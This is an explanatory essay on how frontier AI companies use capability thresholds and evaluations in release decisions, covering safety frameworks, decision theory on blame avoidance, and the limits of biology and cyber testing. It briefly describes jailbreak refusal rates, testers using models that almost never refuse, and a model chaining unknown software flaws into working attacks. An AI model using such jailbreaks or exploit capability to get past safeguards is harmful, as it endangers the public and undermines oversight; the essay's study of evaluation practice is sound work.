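# Capability thresholds in frontier AI: do they inform release decisions or protect the people who make them?

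## What are capability thresholds, and how do they enter a release decision?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Before a company releases one, its staff usually test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Such a test is called a capability evaluation, and it measures what a model can do rather than what users will ask of it. The company compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability, described in advance, at which it says stronger safeguards or other steps are needed. Safeguards lower the risk from a model. They include filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds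 to safeguards and specifies who decides.

Biological weapons are the standard example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the person could have had anyway, and OpenAI sets that baseline at unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them. On a literal reading, a model that helped a novice produce a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's definition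 and perhaps not Anthropic's. Neither definition contains a number, so someone has to judge how much help is enough to meet it.

A company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its High level, so in most cases the threshold affects how and when it releases the model.

These policies are built on if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready or else delay. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea at length, but companies had begun the practice a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed it under the name Responsible Scaling Policies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. Anthropic published the first version of its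 policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024, according to the version list in its *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include, as OpenAI noted at the time, a pledge to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have done so, including Microsoft, Meta, Naver and G42. Some laws now require such frameworks, and the companies have rewritten theirs more than once.

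### Why capability rather than compute or risk

A company or a legislature could instead set a threshold for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶. Developers can calculate this number themselves and estimate it before training begins. But it is a poor measure of a model's abilities in a particular field such as biology, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds in the framework it wrote for regulators but not in its own Preparedness Framework.

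A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In aircraft certification, for example, engineers must show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold for biological weapons might allow a model to add at most some fraction of a percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

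Such a limit is hard to apply because the expected harm depends on more than the model's capabilities. Suppose people make *n* serious attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, and a successful attack kills *D* people. The model then adds about *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*D* expected deaths a year. Capability evaluations help estimate *p*₁ − *p*₀, before any safeguards, but provide little information about *n* or *D*. In an invented example, the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 400 expected deaths a year if there are two attempts a year, but 20 if there is one attempt a decade. Testing the model can't establish which rate of attempts is correct, and the rate may itself rise as the task gets easier.

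Capability thresholds are useful partly because a company can test a model's capabilities in-house before release. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if evaluations can measure it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges, however, that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Thresholds also help with planning, because engineers who know which capabilities will call for stronger safeguards can start building them as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

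Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these directly limit how much danger is acceptable, but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The advice seems right, and its first step matters most. Someone has to judge how much added risk is tolerable before "meaningful assistance" can have a definite meaning, and a company that sets no risk threshold makes that judgment without writing it down.

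The published frameworks only partly specify how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its framework for regulators uses a lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Both definitions set a level of severity but no probability. Google DeepMind's staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so. To release a model past that level, the company requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", given factors such as the strength of the safeguards and the scope of the release. This condition doesn't specify how much added risk the company would tolerate.

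### From test to release

OpenAI describes its procedure in enough detail to follow a single model through it. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI reported on it at several points during the procedure. The threshold at issue was in cybersecurity, but the same procedure applies to biology.

OpenAI's own staff start by testing models during development and before release. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests that measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. In biology, these tests cover the process from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals, and they give it the strongest settings and the best available tools. Even so, OpenAI treats the result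 as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold, which describes what a novice could achieve with the model. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from Astra's test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the level above High, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. From August 7 the company required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

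Next, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts or a study in a real biology laboratory. OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the group does not have to follow the scores and can discount a result if it doubts the test. OpenAI has also treated some models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule that out.

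Astra received this kind of closer study. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's staff worried that the test material had appeared in its training data. They built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor on it. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

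When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI prepares a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes how the planned release could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each route to that harm, how well they work, and how much risk remains. For the biology threshold, OpenAI might argue that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitors would catch a malicious user in time, or that only people it trusts have access. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. It may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions. Astra's safeguards included refusals and restricted access. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI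 at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes every final decision and may reject the group's recommendations. It could hold back a model the group had cleared or release one the group wanted to delay. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, because the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision where necessary, but the procedure gives nobody outside the company a veto.

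The public sees the evidence last, in a system card, the document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. The company promises to disclose the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area and its reasoning for the decision, though it may redact details. It does not promise to disclose its advisers' recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation, but an outsider can read a whole system card without learning whether leadership followed it. OpenAI can also correct a card after release, and it revised Astra's several times in September. One revision added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

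### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover many of the same capabilities as OpenAI, but they differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold and in who makes the final decision.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons; also novel weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats, beyond the tools of 2021; also cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Closeness to critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; also cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
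| What a crossing triggers | For the basic weapons threshold, protections at least as strong as the company's existing ones, plus analysis in a Risk Report | High: safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | An assessment of the remaining risk and, at critical levels, a safety case |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | The CEO or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision | An internal governance function |

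OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three, but the Critical cyber threshold the company quoted for Astra in September 2026 is worded almost identically. A revision is likely. In August OpenAI announced it would "evolve" the framework, and in late September it was working on rules for the safety documents it wants before major training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

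Anthropic ties its thresholds less closely to single releases. For each threshold, its policy lists what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but the company does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For the basic weapons threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters on answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic gives its main written judgment in a Risk Report on the overall risk of its models, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed in public, it publishes a separate analysis.

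Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members.

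Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is designed to reach before it reaches a critical capability level, so that the company has time to respond. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually includes new safeguards, but Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead if the risk still looks acceptable and the critical level still looks distant. The current version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also has a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which prompt a proportionate response to risks that are significant but not yet severe. A model past a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a designated internal body must approve the safety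 case before a broad release.

The companies also differ in when their boards must act. OpenAI's board can reverse a release but does not have to approve one. Anthropic's board and Trust normally learn of a decision after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. They must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

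## How can one tell whether a threshold informs a decision or protects the people who make it?

At all three companies, people make the final decision and may weigh a test result against other evidence. They can let the result guide them, or decide on other grounds and cite it afterwards. A threshold is a decision aid if the test result can change what the company does, and on average changes it for the better. It is cover if people use it to defend a decision that the result barely affected. An outsider may see the same test, threshold and release in both cases. Decision theory helps to tell them apart because it specifies when a result should change an action.

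### When a result should change the decision

Suppose a company must choose whether to add safeguards to a model that may be dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is. If the model is safe, the safeguards cost *C* for nothing, through lost sales and refusals that get in the way of biology students. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards avert a net loss *L*, which is the harm they prevent minus what they cost. (*L* is an average, and allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model.) Adding safeguards therefore gains *pL* on average and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. They are worth adding when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

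*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If needless safeguards would cost $10 million and needed ones would save a net $190 million, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 10/200, or 5%. If needed safeguards would save a net $990 million, this cutoff falls to 1%. The worse the harm, the smaller the probability of danger that justifies safeguards. A company can define a capability threshold without working out such a cutoff.

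The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied the same reasoning to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and act on the result. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test makes sense only between the two, because otherwise the result would not change the treatment. Doctors can calculate both thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

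Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of models like the one being tested are dangerous, and that the company's test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 70% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 630 pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 3.1% chance (20/650) of being dangerous. The other 350 models fail, and 80 of them are dangerous, so failing the test raises the chance from 10% to about 22.9%.

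With a cutoff of 5%, the test result determines whether the company should add safeguards: it should after a fail, but need not after a pass. With a cutoff of 1%, it should add them either way. A pass is still evidence of safety, since it cuts the probability of danger by more than two thirds, to 3.1%. But that is above the 1% cutoff, so citing the pass as a reason to omit safeguards protects the people who made the decision rather than informing it. Anyone who cites it that way is committed to a cutoff above 3.1%, which implies that the benefit of safeguards when they are needed is less than about 32 times their burden when they are not. Critics can then dispute that ratio, which is more useful than disputing whether the company takes safety seriously.

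The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by seeing a result before acting. At the 5% cutoff, a company without the test should put safeguards on every model, which would waste $10 million on nine models in ten, or an average of $9 million per model. If it follows the test instead, it wastes an average of $2.7 million on safe models that fail and loses $3.8 million through dangerous models that pass, for a total of $6.5 million. The test is therefore worth up to $2.5 million per model. At the 1% cutoff, losses from dangerous models that pass rise to $19.8 million, so following the test costs $22.5 million per model, compared with $9 million for ignoring it and putting safeguards on every model. For a pass to justify omitting safeguards at that cutoff, a test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 94% of dangerous models.

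In real decisions, danger comes in degrees, safeguards can be partial, and nobody knows *p*, *C* or *L* precisely. A test that can't change the current release may still be worth paying for if its result helps with something else, such as choosing which safeguards to build for the next model. But the test serves as cover when people cite it as the reason for the release.

### Why people want the protection

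These calculations omit a benefit to the people who order the test. If a model causes harm, a manager who released it after it passed a test is in a much better position than one who released it untested. So the manager has a reason to test even when no result could change the plan.

Management researchers call the general pattern defensive decision-making. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes one option is best for the organization but deliberately chooses another for personal protection. The paper opens with a manager who has already decided what to do and hires consultants to endorse the decision, so that they can take the blame if it fails.

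Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a "defensive component". The average was 2.5, or 25%. About 80% of the managers admitted to at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Artinger and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, since people tend to underreport such behavior and superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have passed the invitation on. But the wording of the question may have inflated the numbers. Managers read that defensive decisions are frequent before being asked about their own, and a decision can have a defensive component without being the worse choice. The survey is good evidence that the behavior was common in this administration, but the 25% figure may not apply to a technology company.

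The managers' reasons may carry over better to AI companies. Of the examples they gave, 35% concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% concerned giving in to superiors. Most did not regard legal consequences as an important cause. Managers also reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams looked for the causes of a failure instead of someone to blame. That was a correlation, but a later experiment, which gave scenarios to 315 managers, supports a causal link. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports that defensive decisions increased when managers both lacked psychological safety (the confidence that they could speak up without punishment) and had leaders who scored low on authenticity. If the same holds in an AI company, its managers would still want to protect themselves from blame even if the company were protected from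 lawsuits.

Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. Similarly, staff at an AI company could use a threshold to defend a hasty release or to avoid responsibility for a reasonable one.

The accounting scholar Michael Power describes how such habits spread through whole organizations. An auditor's primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation because of it. Power (2004) argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* that professions, companies and governments were putting more and more effort into secondary risks, often leaving less for the primary ones. In one of his examples, university teachers protected themselves by writing blander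 references for students, so employers learned less from the references and began to hire consultants to investigate applicants. His evidence is impressionistic, as he acknowledges of his own reading of two decades of accountancy magazines, but the mechanism is plausible wherever people can suffer for what they write.

Power's earlier book, *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, examines the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. An audit becomes a ritual when it reassures people without giving them much information about what worries them. Power's lecture describes one way this happens. Auditors have tended to give opinions on management's processes because it is hard to establish whether controls are effective and they fear liability if they get it wrong. An auditor of a safety framework could likewise confirm that staff ran every test, wrote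 every report and convened the advisory group without knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

Political scientists have studied this behavior as blame avoidance. According to Brendan Boerbaitz's review of Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game*, the book distinguishes three strategies. Officials can influence how the public sees an event, arrange formal responsibility so that blame falls elsewhere, or choose policies and procedures that are easy to defend. Strict protocols are an example of the third strategy, and a capability threshold used as cover would be another. An advisory committee can spread responsibility, but Hood's *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (2002) describes a difficulty with this. Politicians who choose all their experts from one school of thought are more likely to get a unanimous opinion to hide behind, but other experts are then more likely to contest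 it, and the politicians end up sharing the blame. A company whose leadership appoints its own safety advisers faces a similar trade-off.

*Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examines how organizations in six UK systems of risk regulation responded to demands for openness. Only three of the systems came under substantial pressure. Responses varied, but overall they were consistent with organizations partly carrying on in their established ways and partly responding to pressure in stages, with an emphasis on preventing blame. Case studies of so few systems can't establish how common this pattern is.

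Numbers can protect decision-makers by making their decisions look impersonal. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) argued that people often turn to quantification in response to outside pressure, especially where elites are weak, outsiders suspect private negotiation, and trust is scarce. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, was an early user of cost-benefit analysis for dams and waterways. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the Corps mixed objective and subjective judgments because it had to look impartial while respecting the customs of Congress. If Porter is right, we should expect AI companies to publish more scores as legislators and the public press them harder, whether or not the scores improve their decisions. But closed, informal regulation has problems too. The review contrasts Britain's use of it with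 the American reliance on open, quantitative analysis, and partly blames the British style for the epidemic of mad cow disease, during which the government failed to create a database of affected herds.

### What fixed rules are good for

A threshold may be easy to defend because it is a good rule. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), provides the usual framework for this question. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometers an hour, has its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. A rule takes more work to write than a standard because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but it takes less work to apply because people don't have to work out the answer in each case. Rules are therefore the better choice where many similar decisions will come up.

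By this definition, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is a standard, and a score that staff set before running an automated test is a rule. Choosing a score carefully takes work, but a company that runs the same test on every new model can reuse the score. If no model has yet shown an ability, staff may know too little to write a sensible rule for it, and a standard may be the best they can do.

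Fixed rules also make decisions more consistent. Two teams that see the same score will reach the same conclusion, and an outsider can check that they did. The rules also protect subordinates. Giving in to superiors was one of the most common examples in the German survey, and an employee who wants to delay a profitable release is in a stronger position if they can point to a written threshold.

Perhaps the best argument for a rule is that it can help people resist pressure. Nobody knows before a test which score will be convenient, but once the result is in, a team a week from launch has a strong reason to look for faults in a fail and little reason to look for them in a pass. Suppose the company in the example lets a failing model try two more versions of the test and accepts any pass. Each retry may seem reasonable at the time. But if the results are independent, a dangerous model's chance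 of passing rises from 20% to 49%, and the probability that a passing model is dangerous rises from 3.1% to 5.3%. With a cutoff of 5%, a pass no longer justifies omitting safeguards.

Any rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. A speed limit forbids some safe driving on an empty road and permits some dangerous driving in fog. Likewise, a fixed score will flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and people who follow it without thinking will repeat the error every time. A company that uses a rule therefore also needs a way to depart from it, and the conditions for doing so affect whether people use the rule to make decisions or to protect themselves.

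### Five tests

People rarely admit that they used a threshold to protect themselves, so tests for this have to rely on conduct that leaves a trace. The theory and research above suggest five questions. In the fourth, an override is a decision that goes against what the threshold indicates.

| Question | Sign of a decision aid | Sign of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Could the result have changed the action? | The company has different plans for a pass and a fail | It would do the same after either |
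| Did the company fix the threshold before it had the result? | A dated document gives the score and the method | Staff choose or move the score once they know the result |
| Which way does the company resolve ambiguous results? | The way that its earlier evidence and the costs of error support | Whichever way suits the release plan |
| What does an override cost, and whom? | Whoever departs from the threshold must give reasons, and whoever follows it must answer for doing so | Leadership can override it for free, or staff are safe if they follow a result they know is wrong |
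| Does anyone check later outcomes against the decision? | Staff look for their own errors and correct the test | Nobody returns to the question after release |

The most important question is whether the result could have changed the company's action. If not, it had no value for that decision, however carefully the company obtained it. Outsiders seldom know a company's estimates of *p*, *C* and *L*, but they can ask what score would have delayed the release and whether the company had left time and money for a delay. A long run of passes proves little by itself, because it can happen even if the company would have acted on every fail. In the example, 65% of models pass, so five in a row would all pass about 12% of the time.

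A change made after the result can be justified. Staff may find that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, or that a software fault had spoiled the scores. The change is suspect if they would not have looked for the problem, or made the same correction, had the result gone the other way. A company that investigates only failed tests is in effect giving its models the extra attempts described above.

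An ambiguous result does not always justify safeguards. If safe and dangerous models are equally likely to produce an inconclusive result, the result leaves the probability of danger at the original 10%. Safeguards are then warranted if the cutoff is 5%, but not if it is 15%. OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule that out, which makes sense if its cutoff is low. A company that treated such models as below the threshold would need to explain why it thought danger unlikely or the safeguards so burdensome.

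A threshold can be too easy or too hard to override. If leaders can set a result aside without giving a reason, the threshold does not constrain them. If staff are blamed for every override that goes wrong but never for following the threshold, they will follow it even when they know its result is wrong. For example, an expert might get useful help with a pathogen from a model that has passed all its automated tests. Reporting this could start a conflict and delay the launch, whereas a colleague who accepts the pass can point to the tests if something goes wrong. That colleague is making a defensive decision in the German survey's sense, even though the company has formally followed its policy.

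Checking outcomes is the hardest of these because catastrophes are rare and companies release few models. Suppose ten models pass the test in the example, and people would eventually discover any dangerous one. The chance that all ten are safe is about 73%, compared with about 35% if the test were useless and each model still had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A clean record is therefore only about twice as likely with the real test. A company can learn faster from lesser events by recording misuse, retesting old models with better tools, and noting when outside experts get more out of a model than the company's own staff did.

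### When one threshold does both

A threshold can inform a decision and also protect the people who make it. Boerbaitz illustrates Hood's argument with an agency director who responds to a failure by handing some responsibilities to an advisory board. If the board both deflects blame from the director and improves the agency's work, it makes little sense to ask which of the two it is for. Hood argues that blame can also help to establish who is responsible, and a company that expects blame for skipping a test has a reason to run it. Someone who ran a good test and acted on the result deserves some protection from blame if the model turns out to be dangerous, as 3.1% of models that pass will.

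A threshold can stop informing decisions without anyone changing it. Suppose the next model is more capable, and before testing, staff would put the probability of danger at 40% instead of 10%. A pass on the same test would lower that only to 16%. If safeguards are required above 5%, they are needed whatever the result. Once the starting probability exceeds about 15.6%, which Pauker and Kassirer would call the test-treatment threshold, a pass can no longer justify omitting them. The company may run the same test, apply the same score and write the same paragraph in its system card, but the result will then only protect the people who make the decision. To prevent this, the company has to improve its tests as its models improve.

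Good faith doesn't settle the question either. Power calls it "completely rational" for individuals to invest in avoiding blame, and does not fault individual teachers, accountants or doctors for the result. Public spirit may not prevent defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) reports no significant direct relationship between public service motivation and defensive decisions in a survey of 144 German public financial managers, though the sample is small enough to have missed a modest effect. Boerbaitz points out that motives are also hard to establish, because an observer must either expose them directly or guess at them from the consequences.

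Even with honest staff, a company may have a different cutoff from the public's. In the earlier case, needed safeguards would save $990 million and the cutoff is 1%. If the company would bear only a fifth of that loss, it would save $198 million, and its own cutoff would be 10/208, or about 4.8%. A pass leaves the probability of danger at 3.1%, which is below the company's cutoff, so the result does decide whether the company adds the safeguards. Its staff could omit them for that reason and report the decision accurately, although by the public's cutoff the safeguards were due before anyone ran the test.

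## Can evaluations show which side of a threshold a model is on?

The calculations so far assumed a test with known error rates. Nobody knows these rates for a real biology test, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous to try it on. Companies therefore have to argue from the scores alone. They also need different evidence to show that a model is above a threshold (ruling it in) than to show that it is below (ruling it out).

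One clear demonstration can show that a model is above a threshold, provided the task is the dangerous one or very close to it. To show that a model is below the threshold, a company has to establish that no realistic user could get the dangerous ability out of it, and no single failed test can do that. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a failure does not set an upper bound on what a model can do, although a success does set a lower bound. Better prompts, better tools or further training might turn the failure into a success.

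Both kinds of evidence are hard to get in biology. Staff can't let a novice try to build a weapon with a model's help, so they test parts of the work, such as knowledge of virology. A model that lacks this knowledge can hardly help with the whole task, so a low score is good evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, since a model can answer questions well and still be of little use in the laboratory.

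As a hypothetical example, suppose 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless models of the same generation would outscore human experts on a virology quiz. If 10% of models are dangerous, the probability that a particular model is dangerous falls to about 1% if it scores below the experts, but rises only to about 11% if it outscores them. Once nearly every new model outscores the experts, the company learns almost nothing from the quiz.

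### The zone of ambiguity

In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its biology testing. Its models now succeed at most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't strongly support the conclusion that it is high either. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer.

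Anthropic responded by putting the safeguards in place anyway. That dealt with its own models, but the company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. Its uncertainty made for what the post calls "a weak external case", because convincing a competitor takes firmer evidence than a company needs to act on its own.

Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get firmer evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The post does not name the trial, but the largest public one appeared six days before the post.

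### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they made was a harmless one used in gene therapy. They got goals and an inventory of materials, but no protocols.

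The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biology were switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (*P* = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

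The models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, and a very large effect is unlikely. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62. The companies' definitions contain no number, so it isn't clear how large an increase would cross a threshold. The trial is fairly good evidence that these models were below a threshold set at a tripling, but the best estimate would put them at a threshold set at a 1.4-fold increase.

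The main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. At the rate they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and a determined attacker might practice more. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

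The models also changed during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session. Hong and colleagues published the results six months later, in February 2026, and companies had continued to release models in the meantime. A slow trial can still calibrate faster tests by showing what a given quiz score indicates about performance in the laboratory. But that relationship may change as models get better at the tasks novices struggled with, such as choosing the right DNA fragments.

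Many biologists think laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing and watching rather than reading. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on this idea may create a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because of the tacit knowledge involved, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some tacit knowledge may be available on video. But almost no one completed the other two core tasks, so the trial only partly supports Brent and McKelvey's argument.

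### How a test can mislead

The simplest source of error is too few trials. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 30 times in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 10% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 straight failures. A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can recognize a good answer and try again, since 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

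Actual tests often use fewer trials than this. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, eight attempts at designing RNA sequences. The model did well, but if it had failed all eight times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%. There can be even fewer human judgments. Three chemists rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much the model would help with a weapon. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0.

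More attempts don't help if testers fail to draw out what the model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaws on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave it better tools and procedures, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A company relying on the 5% result would have badly underestimated the model.

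An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, suggests that the RNA test may be a milder case. Human participants had two to three hours, at a market wage of perhaps $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had one million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommend that Anthropic report how the model's score changes with more computation, which would show whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out.

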